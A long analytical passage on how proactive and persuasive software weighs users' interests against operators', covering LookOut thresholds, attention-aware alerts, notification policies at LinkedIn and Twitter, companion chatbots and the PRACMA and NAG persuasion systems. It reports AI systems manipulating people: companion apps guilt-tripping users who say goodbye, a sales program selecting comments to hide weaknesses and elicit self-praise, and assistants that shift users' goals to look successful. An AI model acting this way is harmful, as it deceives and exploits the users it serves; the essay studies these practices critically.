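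The label records what people did, though, not whether they were glad they did it. For a calendar the gap is probably small, since few people make appointments on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) argues that engagement is a good guide to users' utility when users make all their decisions deliberately, but that the two can diverge otherwise. Horvitz doesn't say whether a calendar that LookOut itself had opened counted as evidence. If it did, the program would have confirmed its own guesses, much as the experts watching Excel users did.

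Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a similar threshold in a language-model assistant but separate needing help from accepting it. The assistant makes an offer only if

p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing a chance to help. With equal costs, the offer needs a 50% chance of acceptance if the user certainly needs help, and a 91% chance if the probability of need is only 10%.

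Fu and colleagues tested the assistant on 233 recorded clips of coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the model used to train it. Three language models labeled the offers as wanted or unwanted, and on a sample of events their labels matched people's 89% of the time. In a test of the thresholds alone, however, 28% of offers were unwanted with a fixed threshold of 50%, compared with 32% with the threshold that adjusts to need. The researchers attribute the adjustable threshold's worse result to poorly calibrated estimates of need, which the formula relies on to give good decisions.

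The developer can adjust the penalties for false alarms and missed chances. Suppose the developer cuts the penalty for a false alarm to a tenth of the penalty for a missed chance. If a user has a 10% probability of needing help, the system will then make any offer the user is at least 50% likely to accept. This will include offers that people tend to accept without needing them.

### Changing one number

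Horvitz meant the utilities to be the user's, and one of the paper's principles is that the system should have the manners of a benevolent assistant. But suppose the calendar window carries advertising, so the operator assigns an unwanted pop-up a utility of 0.8 instead of the user's 0.3, and agrees with the user about the other three outcomes. The utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want it falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the threshold p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

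When a message has p = 0.3 and asking is not an option, a program that uses the user's utilities waits, which gives both the user and the operator an expected utility of 0.75. If the program uses the operator's utilities instead, it opens the calendar, which raises the operator's expected utility to 0.86 and lowers the user's to 0.51.

A company might instead average the two sets of utilities, to serve its customers and make money. The average for an unwanted pop-up is 0.55, which puts the threshold at about 0.37:

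| Utilities in the program | Threshold without a question | With a question: asks from | With a question: acts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Equal mixture | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Operator's | 0.14 | never | 0.14 |

The question disappears from the last row because the operator, who is assumed to value questions as the user does, gets more utility from a pop-up than from a question at every probability. Asking is useful because it helps the program avoid unwanted pop-ups, so there is little reason to ask when the program's utilities barely penalize them.

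With the mixture and no question, the program still waits at p = 0.3. It acts against the user's interests only between 0.37 and 0.5, where the user loses at most about 0.16 per message. It would act at 0.3 only if the operator's share of the mixture exceeded about 69%. However, this compromise depends on how the utilities are scaled, and utilities have no natural unit. If the operator multiplies all of its utilities by ten, its own threshold stays at 0.14, but the threshold of the "equal" mixture drops from 0.37 to 0.20. An operator can therefore truthfully say that it weighs users' interests equally and still get nearly the threshold it wants.

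An auditor who finds a threshold of 0.14 also can't tell from the number why it is low, and has to ask where the utilities came from. Horvitz uses a graph to show that raising u(A,¬G), the utility of acting when the user doesn't have the goal, lowers p*. His example, a bigger screen, is an innocent reason for the increase, but advertising revenue also raises this utility and lowers p*.

Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit on which actions the program may consider, rather than as a penalty to weigh against gains, because a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty.

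### What better information does

It seems natural that a program that understands its user better will serve them better. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem close to this, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of the person who decides with it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

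For the proof, let k stand for a possible result of looking at the evidence and j for an action. Let f(j,k) be the probability of result k times the expected utility of action j given that result. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result, while someone who doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them. The theorem compares the two:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can still choose the same action every time. It is larger unless one action is best whatever the result. The proof assumes that the decider updates by Bayes' rule, and that looking takes no time, effort or money and doesn't change the facts in question.

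The same utilities appear on both sides, and they belong to the party whose values the program uses to choose the action. A better user model therefore never lowers that party's expected utility, but it can lower everyone else's. Tomasik (2013), in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, explains that this happens because new information leads an agent to switch to actions that are better by its own values but may be worse by those of others.

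Three hypothetical versions of LookOut illustrate this. In each, 10% of messages call for scheduling and the program can't ask the user. The first version has no further information, and it waits under either party's utilities. The second has a rough classifier that gives a third of messages a 30% chance of calling for scheduling and the rest no chance. The third has a classifier that is always certain and always right.

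| What the program knows | User's expected utility, user's utilities installed | User's expected utility, operator's installed | Operator's expected utility, operator's installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10% average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rough classifier | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Certainty | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the system uses the operator's utilities, the user is best off with a perfect model and worst off with a mediocre one. Certainty helps because the user and the operator disagree only about how much risk of an unwanted pop-up to accept. If there is no doubt about what the user wants, both prefer that the system act when the user wants the calendar and wait otherwise.

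In the earlier example of the person lost in a menu, certainty about who wants help makes users worse off on average. If 10% of users want help and the program can't identify them, the operator prefers to show everyone the missing command, which gives users an average utility of −1. If the program can identify exactly who wants help, it shows those people the upgrade offer. The users' average utility falls to −2, while the operator's rises from 1 to 1.3. Greater accuracy can't align their interests in this case, because the user's need for help is what makes the upgrade offer worthwhile for the operator.

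A program like LookOut, which would otherwise wait, benefits the user if the share of its actions that the user wanted is higher than the user's own p*. The rough classifier fails this test because its share is 30% and the threshold is 50%. About 77% of the PRISM assistant's offers were wanted, which is good enough for people who find an unwanted offer up to about three times as bad as a wanted one is good.

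The effect of more information also depends on what the program would do without it. Suppose p = 0.3 for every message, so that with the operator's utilities the program always opens the calendar. More evidence can then only make it hold back sometimes, which is what the user wants. Certainty would raise the user's expected utility from 0.51 to 0.93 and the operator's from 0.86 to 0.93. Tomasik similarly concludes, about agents in general, that you have more to gain from another agent's learning if it currently acts against your wishes, and more to lose if it happens to agree with you.

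Often the program only advises, and the user makes the final decision. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, studied a decision-maker who depends on an adviser with different utilities. With two possible states and two actions, as in LookOut, the decision-maker can do no better than to ignore the adviser or follow the adviser's preferred plan.

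In one of Green's examples, the two states are equally likely. Choosing the right action earns the decision-maker 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while the adviser gets 4 and 2. If the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, both want to follow it, and each expects 2.25. Better evidence sometimes shows for certain that it is state 2, but at other times leaves the odds even. At even odds, the adviser recommends the action for state 1, although the action for state 2 would be better for the decision-maker. The adviser's expected utility rises to 2.5, and the decision-maker's falls to 2, which is what they could get by ignoring the advice. Being free to refuse advice limits a user's losses, but a better-informed adviser can still leave them worse off.

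Finer information can even leave both sides worse off. In a comment printed with Green's paper, Andrew Postlewaite describes a case where it makes the adviser and the decision-maker disagree about the actions that had served them best. The decision-maker can no longer trust the adviser's reports and settles for actions that are worse for both. Good's theorem doesn't rule out the adviser's loss, because the adviser isn't the one who acts.

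Green's decision-maker knows what the adviser wants. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) study users who don't realise how much a shopping platform knows. Some products in their model are "glossy", meaning that they are low in quality but the buyer sees no sign of it for a while. The platform can identify these products from data about similar customers. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform gains little from selling them and guides people toward better ones, so both sides benefit. If the gloss lasts, the platform sells users the glossy products, which raises its profits but leaves users worse off than if it had no such data. A wider choice of products then makes users even worse off, because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from.

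The result assumes that users learn nothing from what the platform chooses to show them, and many people are more suspicious than that. Still, the model includes how soon users find out that an action was bad for them, which the LookOut example leaves out. Users notice an unwanted calendar at once, and an operator who shows too many will lose customers. That loss lowers the operator's own u(A,¬G) and moves its threshold back toward the user's. By contrast, users may take years to discover that a chatbot recommended a poor investment.

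*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) shows that people can benefit from an algorithm even when its preferences differ from theirs, partly because it makes different mistakes than they do. Similarly, a user should choose LookOut with the operator's utilities over no LookOut at all if its classifier is good enough.

### When the goal can change

All of these calculations assume that the user either wants to schedule something or doesn't, and that the program's action doesn't change this. Tang and colleagues instead treat the user's goals as something an assistant's actions can change. For example, a pop-up calendar might well give someone the idea of scheduling a meeting.

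Suppose LookOut opens the calendar for 100 messages with p = 0.3. Thirty of the readers want to schedule something, and the open calendar prompts 23 of the other 70 to make an appointment too. The log then contains 53 appointments. That is above the user's threshold of 50%, so acting appears to have been right even by the user's own utilities.

Acting lowered people's utility by an average of 0.24 per message, measured by the goals they had before the calendar opened, but it looks like a success by the goals they had afterwards. We can't use the four utilities to decide which assessment is right, because they assign value only to meeting a goal, not to acquiring one. A program that can change people's goals can also raise its score by changing them, though whether training leads systems to do this is a separate question. Some of the 23 may be pleased to have been reminded of a meeting they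 needed, while others may have merely filled an afternoon, but the log doesn't distinguish between these cases.

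## Estimating attention: when to interrupt and when to distract

A program like LookOut has to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be to raise its threshold when the user is concentrating. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes how a program can make this estimate from moment to moment by inferring where the user's attention is.

### When an alert is worth its cost

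The main variable in the Bayesian network is the user's focus of attention. Its states include concentrated writing, browsing documents, sitting in a meeting, casual conversation and travel. Appointments, the time of day and approaching deadlines affect how likely each state is. The evidence comes from sounds in the office, the application in use, and mouse and keyboard activity. A fuller version also links the user's current focus to their previous one, since someone who was in a meeting a minute ago is probably still there.

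Each kind of alert A has a cost C(A, F) for a user in state F. The program doesn't know the state for certain, so it averages over all of them, given the evidence E:

Expected cost of alerting = Σ C(A, F) × p(F|E)

Keeping quiet also has a cost, because messages lose value while they wait. The researchers sort emails into classes of urgency, each with its own constant rate of loss. A text classifier estimates how likely an email is to belong to each class, and the average rate is the email's expected criticality. People check their email anyway, so an alert prevents only the loss that would occur before they next looked:

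Value of alerting = expected criticality × expected time until the user would look unprompted

The program sends the alert if this value is greater than the expected cost, so that the net value is positive.

As an invented example, suppose an alert does 10 units of harm if the user is focused and 1 if they are idle, and the program assigns equal probability to each. The expected harm is 5.5. If an email loses 0.25 units of value each minute it goes unread, and the user would otherwise see it in 20 minutes, an alert is worth 5, so the program waits. If the user wouldn't look for an hour, the alert is worth 15 and the program sends it. Four emails worth 2 each don't justify separate alerts, but they may justify one alert that lists them all, as long as the longer alert isn't much more distracting.

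The classifier learned urgency from about 1,500 emails. It used clues such as the sender's place in the organisation, future dates and phrases like "as soon as possible". One of the researchers scored 200 of their own emails for urgency, and these scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the classifier's estimates. That is a strong correlation, but it comes from one inbox, whose owner had helped design the system. Many Microsoft employees tried an early version called Priorities, but the full calculation of net value ran only in a more advanced prototype. The researchers report no test of whether the prototype's alerts came at good moments.

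A later system, the Notification Platform, covered several devices and about 15 states of attention. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes how it compared different ways of delivering each message, from a small silent picture on the screen to a full-size window with a loud chime. Costs were in dollars, based on what users said they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption. The inbox showed the net value of alerting the user to each message, and messages with a negative value waited. A device could also receive a message with a deadline and look for a good moment to deliver it before then. Users could change the costs with sliders, so the calculation used their own utilities.

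### Learning when someone is busy

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) trained models on recordings of people in their offices. Software logged the participants' computer activity and calendars, and a microphone picked up conversation. One camera tracked whether they were looking at the screen, and another filmed over their shoulders. The participants later watched the video and marked when an interruption would have been slightly, moderately or highly disruptive.

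The two main participants each provided five hours of recordings, which the researchers divided into more than 8,000 two-second slices per person. They trained each person's model on a random 85% of the slices and tested it on the rest:

| Information used | Correct, first person | Correct, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common level) | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar, microphone and camera | 57% | 58% |
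| Computer activity | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Everything | 73% | 64% |

Adding the microphone and camera to computer activity and calendar data gained only 4 points for one person and 1 for the other. Ordinary office software could therefore make this estimate nearly as well without a microphone or camera.

The accuracies are probably too high, though. The first person's level changed only 202 times in five hours, so the average stretch at one level lasted about a minute and a half. Because the test slices were chosen at random, nearly every one had neighbours from the same stretch in the training data. Predicting the person's level on a new day would have been harder.

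The models also didn't transfer between people. When Horvitz and Apacible tested each person's model on the other person, it was right 28% of the time in one case and 32% in the other, slightly worse than picking one of the three levels at random. A model trained on data from both people and a third person scored 55% on the first person, barely above the baseline, and 66% on the second, slightly better than that person's own model.

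*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) used the user's calendar to decide whether a mobile phone should ring. For 100 meetings held back from training, its models correctly predicted how disruptive a call would be in 81 and whether the user would attend in 92. The phone rang only if sending the caller to voicemail would be worse for the user than the interruption. It could also ask beforehand whether the user was going to a meeting, if the answer was likely to be worth the disturbance. Two members of the team used the system for four months.

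### Timing in recent assistants

Some newer assistants watch what people do through a camera and offer help without being asked. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) trained a separate model to choose when to offer help and left the model that composes the help unchanged. This raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed moments and unwanted interventions, by about 12 points when the assistant had been told what to help with, and by about 5 points when it had been given only its general responsibilities.

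*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a study of 24 programmers whose efficiency rose by 17% when suggestions came at natural pauses, such as after finishing a function. When suggestions came too often, programmers started waiting for them instead of trying problems on their own. The 1999 calculation doesn't account for this effect, because it treats each alert as a separate event that doesn't change the user's abilities or habits.

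The user's skill also affects how disruptive an interruption is. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that guides people through practical tasks step by step. One of its 20 participants, who already knew the task, saw no use in waiting for instructions on a short, simple step. According to research on phone notifications reviewed in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people's willingness to receive a message also depends on what it says, who sent it and how they have responded before.

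In a group chat, one message interrupts several people, who may disagree about whether it was welcome. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) therefore presents a benchmark based on the judgements of each conversation's participants. The benchmark allows for more than one good moment to contribute and treats lasting disagreement as information rather than error.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a good moment. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes AI partners that writers can customise, each with rules for when it should step in. In *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), an AI assistant in a shop forecasts the results of five ways of dealing with a customer, including holding back. The shop and the customer may disagree about which result is best.

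### The same estimate with a seller's utilities

Say that an interruption does 10 units of harm to a focused user and 1 to an idle user, as before, and that a message is worth 5 units to either. A seller earns 3 each time someone accepts an offer in a hurry and pays 0.5 for each alert. Suppose that 40% of focused users accept, perhaps because it seems the quickest way to get back to work, but only 10% of idle users do.

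| | User is focused | User is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Net value to the user | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Net value to the seller | 0.4 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

Given the same estimate of a user's attention, a program with the user's utilities sends alerts only when the user is idle, while a program with the seller's utilities sends them only when the user is focused.

The two versions of the program can agree when they are unsure whether the user is focused. The version using the user's utilities sends an alert when the probability that the user is focused is below 44%, and the version using the seller's sends one when it is above 22%. Suppose 30% of users are focused and the program can't tell which. Both versions then alert everyone, which is worth an average of 1.3 to users and 0.07 to the seller.

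With a perfect estimate, the version that uses the user's utilities alerts only idle people and raises the users' average to 2.8. The seller's version alerts only focused people. This triples the seller's average to 0.21 and lowers the users' average to −1.5, even if nobody regrets what they accepted.

The conflict depends on the assumption that focused people accept more often. If the acceptance rates were swapped, the seller would also want to alert only idle people. Swapped rates may be more realistic for messages that ask people to read or watch something, since busy people can dismiss them. A one-click offer is more likely to work on someone who wants the window gone. The Notification Platform's dollar figures would be useful to a seller making such offers, because they measure how much each user would pay to avoid an interruption.

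### Notifications timed for the operator's measure

Some LinkedIn notifications, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary, can wait for days. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn chooses when to send them. Every few hours, the system looks at the first notification in each user's queue and either sends it or puts it back.

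Under an earlier rule, a notification was sent if it would produce a large enough relative increase in the user's chance of visiting the site soon. Raising that chance from 10% to 15% is a 50% increase, but raising it from 60% to 65% is only an 8% increase, so the rule favours people who weren't about to visit anyway. This spares frequent visitors messages they don't need, but it also targets people who may be staying away because they have better things to do.

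The replacement used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices bring the most reward over time, with a visit to the site as the reward. In a week-long test against the earlier rule, visits rose by 0.30% while the number of notifications fell by 3.49%. People clicked on a larger share of the notifications they received and turned off 4.37% fewer with the "unfollow" option.

This helped both users and LinkedIn, mostly by interrupting users less. Unfollows fell only slightly more than notifications did, so the number of unfollows per notification dropped by only about 1%. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the improvement in clicks and unfollows mainly to the lower volume.

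*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a further 0.72% rise in visits over a later reinforcement-learning system at LinkedIn. The newer system's rewards combine predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for sending too many notifications. LinkedIn can adjust each of these separately after training to suit "evolving business priorities", so the company decides how much weight to give the penalty that protects users' attention.

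Instagram has also found a case where the two sides' interests overlap. Its owner, Meta (2022), describes sending fewer daily digests to very active users who would probably see the content anyway. An earlier Meta paper, *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020), describes the frequency of promotional notifications as a trade-off between daily business metrics and computing use.

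Twitter's experiment shows what can happen when the interests don't overlap. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that a system trained only on the immediate response will always send a notification, because the user might open it but can't open one they never receive.

To include later effects, the researchers examined how people's behaviour changed after they had opened or ignored several notifications in a row. People who had ignored several were less likely to open the next. This might be because the notifications had taught them to stop looking, or because they were busy that week. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the effect was causal, so they tried several assumptions and tested the resulting policies for 33 days. The table compares some of these with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if the predicted chance of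 opening it was high enough:

| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, with a higher daily limit | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned policy, 20% of the effect assumed causal | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Learned policy, 40% assumed causal | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |

The second policy was better than the existing rule for both users and Twitter, since people received fewer notifications and more of them used Twitter each day. But sending every notification increased daily use even more, so a company that cared only about daily users over those 33 days would have chosen the policy that interrupted people most. The number of people who kept notifications switched on didn't differ significantly between the policies, so there was little sign in that period that annoying people would hurt Twitter.

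Neither Twitter's policy nor LinkedIn's includes the cost C(A, F) to a busy user. They record visits, clicks and past notifications, and estimate how people will respond. If someone loses their train of thought but opens the notification, that counts as a success. The interruption counts against the system only if it makes the person ignore notifications, turn them off or use the site less. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a user may open a notification without getting any value from it.

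In a 2020 blog post, the language-learning company Duolingo described a system whose reward, a completed lesson, is closer to what its users want. The system chooses the wording of each day's practice reminder, not when to send it. It is a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and gradually favours those that bring the most reward.

Duolingo compared the wordings using about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Some reminders go only to people with long streaks of daily practice, who would probably have done a lesson anyway, so the company compared each reminder only with others sent to similar learners. It found that a reminder works best when it is new to the learner. The algorithm therefore avoids recently sent reminders and spaces out repeats using the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary.

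Duolingo reports that within weeks more people were completing lessons more often, and that tens of thousands of new learners came back. The system helped people who wanted to keep studying, because the company's measure was close to their own goal. But it also searched for the wording most likely to change the minds of people who had decided to stop.

### Catching people as they leave

When someone says goodbye, a chatbot can detect without sensors that it is losing their attention. An assistant that uses the user's utilities should let them go, since any further message is now more likely to be unwelcome. But a company that earns more the longer people chat has a reason to make its chatbot delay them.

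In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when users say goodbye. They first looked for goodbyes in existing conversations with three chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of the conversations contained one, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two authors classified the companions' replies and counted only those on which they agreed. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure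 to 31%.

The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt and hinting at something the user would miss. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been written to be possessive for role-play that users wanted. The audit therefore shows that such replies are common, but not that the companies designed them.

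To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could either leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with a plainer goodbye for comparison, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

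| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I need you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Participants' ratings linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some answered out of politeness. When the companion pretended to hold one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after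 eight that evening.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because "one more thing" invites a reply while an ordinary goodbye ends the conversation. A harmless question about the user's plans for the evening would also invite a reply, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. Still, people who stay while repeating that they are leaving have not changed their minds about leaving.

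In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. People who received it were more curious than those who got an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than that group did. The tactic seems to work without a long relationship or a detailed user model, as long as the app can recognise a goodbye.

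The "one more thing" reply also held people longest without significantly increasing their intention to quit, though they rated it more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. People were reacting to a single imagined exchange, and they might tire of the reply if they heard it every night. But a company that looks for harm only in cancellations and complaints could easily miss this tactic while acting on the cruder ones. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' developers asked for such replies or they emerged from training.

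## Predicting reactions: systems built to sell and to argue

A companion app needs little more than the ability to recognise a goodbye to delay a user who is leaving, but a program that sells a particular car to a particular buyer has to predict how that buyer will react to each thing it could mention. In the 1990s, after an earlier German system had come close, researchers built programs that make such predictions. Their papers openly discuss the persuasive uses.

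### A hotel clerk with a rule against persuasion

HAM-ANS was a German dialogue system of the 1980s. In one of its three applications, it played a hotel clerk who advised guests on rooms. Morik's *User Modelling, Dialog Structure, and Dialog Strategy in HAM-ANS* gives the example of a guest who introduces himself as Doctor Heine from IBM Heidelberg and asks for a double room with a bath.

From this the program guessed that Heine was a rich manager passing through the city. Each guess led to requirements that Heine hadn't mentioned. A desk and a telephone were very important, a television was important, and leisure facilities were an extra. The program used these three grades instead of probabilities, so its user model wasn't Bayesian. It then compared the requirements with each type of room and chose one of four recommendations:

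| Requirements the room meets | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| All of them | Strong |
| All the very important ones, but not all the others | Restricted |
| Some, but not all the very important ones | Weak |
| None | Negative |

Heine got a restricted recommendation. The clerk told him he would enjoy the hotel, and that the room had no television but had a desk, a telephone, a bar and a seating area. Morik wanted the clerk to mention disadvantages so that guests could decide for themselves.

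The clerk could praise the hotel when it suited the guest perfectly and the best available room was neither ideal nor hopeless. If the room met none of the requirements, the negative recommendation took priority. Morik explains that a practical system "should not persuade a user nor has a goal for its own", but adds that persuasion would be interesting for experiments and that the same framework could model it. This would take only a small change, removing the priority rule, so that the clerk could talk about the hotel when it had no suitable room.

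Morik also thought guests should be able to ask "Who do you think I am?" The program couldn't yet answer, but it kept its guesses in a separate list, so this would have been easy to add.

### A used-car seller

PRACMA, built at the University of Saarbrücken, did have a goal of its own. It could play either the seller or the buyer in conversations about a used car. As the seller, it formed a model of the buyer while using that model "to manipulate the buyer's impressions" (Jameson, Kipper and colleagues, 1994, *Cooperating to Be Noncooperative*). As the buyer, it tried to judge the car realistically despite the seller's bias.

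The seller in *Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information* (Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues, 1995) assumes that a buyer rates a car by giving each attribute a value from 0 to 10, multiplying it by the attribute's importance, and adding the results. For example, a mileage under 10,000 might be worth 10 and one between 40,000 and 50,000 only 3. Mileage matters partly because it bears on reliability, so its importance is the weight of reliability in the whole decision times the weight of mileage within reliability.

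Because these weights are uncertain, the seller represents them as probability distributions in a Bayesian network. Before making a statement such as "Its mileage is 40,000", it builds a small network to predict the evaluation shift, which is the change in the buyer's rating of the car. The network combines the mileage the buyer probably expected with how much the buyer probably cares about mileage.

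It is more useful for the seller to predict how much a fact will change the buyer's opinion of the car than how highly the buyer will rate that fact. A buyer may care a lot about mileage, but if they already know the car is a few weeks old, telling them the mileage is low will hardly change their opinion.

The seller also has to estimate the shift directly, because subtracting a "before" estimate from an "after" estimate counts the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the importance of mileage is either 0 or 0.2, and the statement raises the buyer's value for mileage from 4 to 5. Mileage then adds 0 or 0.8 to the car's rating before the statement and 0 or 1 after it. If the seller treats these as independent estimates, the shift could range from −0.8 to +1. But the importance is the same both times, so the shift is either 0 or 0.2.

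In the paper's example, the program calculates that the buyer is slightly more likely to be pleased than disappointed, because 40,000 is slightly more likely to be below what they expected than above it. It predicts that the overall rating will change by at most about 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

When the buyer says "That's good", the program infers that the shift was almost certainly positive. It raises the probability that the buyer had expected a higher mileage, and raises its estimates of how much they care about mileage and about reliability in general. It also slightly raises its estimate of how much customers in general care about mileage, so one buyer's reactions help it predict the next buyer's. The probabilities that link shifts to remarks came indirectly from an unpublished study of how people react in such conversations. The program also treats silence as a reaction and uses it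 as evidence.

### How the seller chooses what to say

If the buyer hadn't responded, the program could have asked "What do you think of that?" It decides whether a question is worth asking by calculating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, measured as variance. Suppose the buyer's weight for reliability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, which gives a variance of 0.01. If 80% of buyers with the higher weight would praise the mileage and only 20% of those with the lower weight would, either answer raises the probability of one weight to 80% and lowers the variance to 0.0064.

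Questions about facts that are good in one way and bad in another are especially informative. High horsepower makes a car sportier but worse for the environment, so the seller can learn from one reaction how much weight the customer gives to both sportiness and environmental impact.

A planning component divides the conversation into phases like those of real sales conversations. The program first asks about the buyer, including their work, and then presents facts about cars. It repeats a step for as long as this seems worthwhile given its model of the buyer. After each move, it gives the buyer a chance to speak, even if its next sentence is ready. But if the buyer interrupts the personal questions to ask about the car, the program can give a minimal answer and return to its own questions.

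The 1995 paper presents this as a way to help people evaluate things, and groups PRACMA with programs that recommend library books and university courses. That description is as accurate as the earlier one about manipulation, because a helper and a seller need the same prediction. Suppose the predicted shifts are +0.2 for mileage, +0.05 for number of doors and −0.3 for fuel consumption. A helper who wanted the buyer to know what mattered most would start with fuel consumption, while a seller would start with mileage and hope the buyer didn't ask about fuel consumption.

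PRACMA's seller works the second way. According to Ndiaye and Jameson, it scores each possible comment by the expected shift in the buyer's evaluation, counting a rise as good and a fall as bad. It also rates how true the comment is and how well it fits the topic, then picks one that scores well overall. Taken literally, this means that a large enough expected shift could outweigh truth. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating permission as a fixed limit.

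The seller can also look one step ahead by running a second copy of PRACMA as the buyer. It gives the copy its estimates of the real buyer's knowledge and preferences, then tries each comment on the copy. It adds the value of the buyer's likely response to the value of the comment.

In Ndiaye and Jameson's example, the seller has just mentioned the back seats. The best comment on its own is that the car has four doors. But if the seller mentions the car's size instead, the simulated buyer asks about the doors anyway, so the seller gets to make both points. The program then checks which other questions the simulated buyer nearly asked, and finds one about fuel consumption, a major weakness of this car. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

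| Comment | Value of the comment alone | Adding the likeliest response | Averaging over likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has four doors" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A remark about the car's size | 0.03 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0.03 + (0.05 − 0.15)/2 = −0.02 |

The sales program therefore avoids the remark about size, because it might prompt the buyer to ask about fuel. The program tells no lies, and the buyer can still ask. An honest adviser with the same prediction would have a reason to make the remark.

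Ndiaye and Jameson point out that anticipating responses matters more to an uncooperative seller than to a cooperative one. A cooperative seller doesn't much mind whether the buyer's next question is about a strength or a weakness. The designer of a program that steers people therefore has more reason to work on predicting their reactions.

The program also counts any praise from the buyer as a gain in itself, on the theory that people who hear themselves praise a car will conclude that they like it and be more inclined to buy. Asking "What do you think of that?" can therefore influence the buyer as well as inform the seller. This is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, since buyers learn nothing about a car from hearing themselves praise it.

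Buyers can use the same technique. Suppose someone doesn't want air conditioning because it harms the environment. If they ask early whether the car has it, the seller will probably infer that they value comfort and start listing comfort features. A buyer who foresees this can wait to ask until the seller knows them better. PRACMA can work this out when it plays the buyer, but most customers don't have such a program.

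Simulating a whole conversation partner was slow, so the program first chose a type of move, such as a comment, and ran the simulation only to decide which comment to make. It could also miss likely responses, because it compared only responses of one type, such as questions. Neither the 1995 paper nor Ndiaye and Jameson's reports a trial with real buyers, so the papers show how PRACMA could plan a sales conversation but not how many cars it would sell.

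### Arguing with a model of the listener's mistakes

NAG, the Nice Argument Generator, came from Monash University in Australia. Its designers called an argument nice if it was persuasive and close to correct. In *A Bayesian Approach to Automating Argumentation*, McConachy, Korb and Zukerman describe its inputs as a claim to argue for, the context, two target ranges for belief in the claim, and an "attitude" parameter.

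Each range applies to a separate Bayesian network. The normative model contains the program's own understanding of the subject and follows the ordinary rules of probability. The user model contains the user's likely beliefs and can include human errors of reasoning. NAG collects evidence related to the claim and calculates how far an argument would move belief in each network. If either result falls outside its range, the program looks for more evidence and tries again. A range might be 50% to 60%, so NAG could aim to leave someone undecided instead of convincing them.

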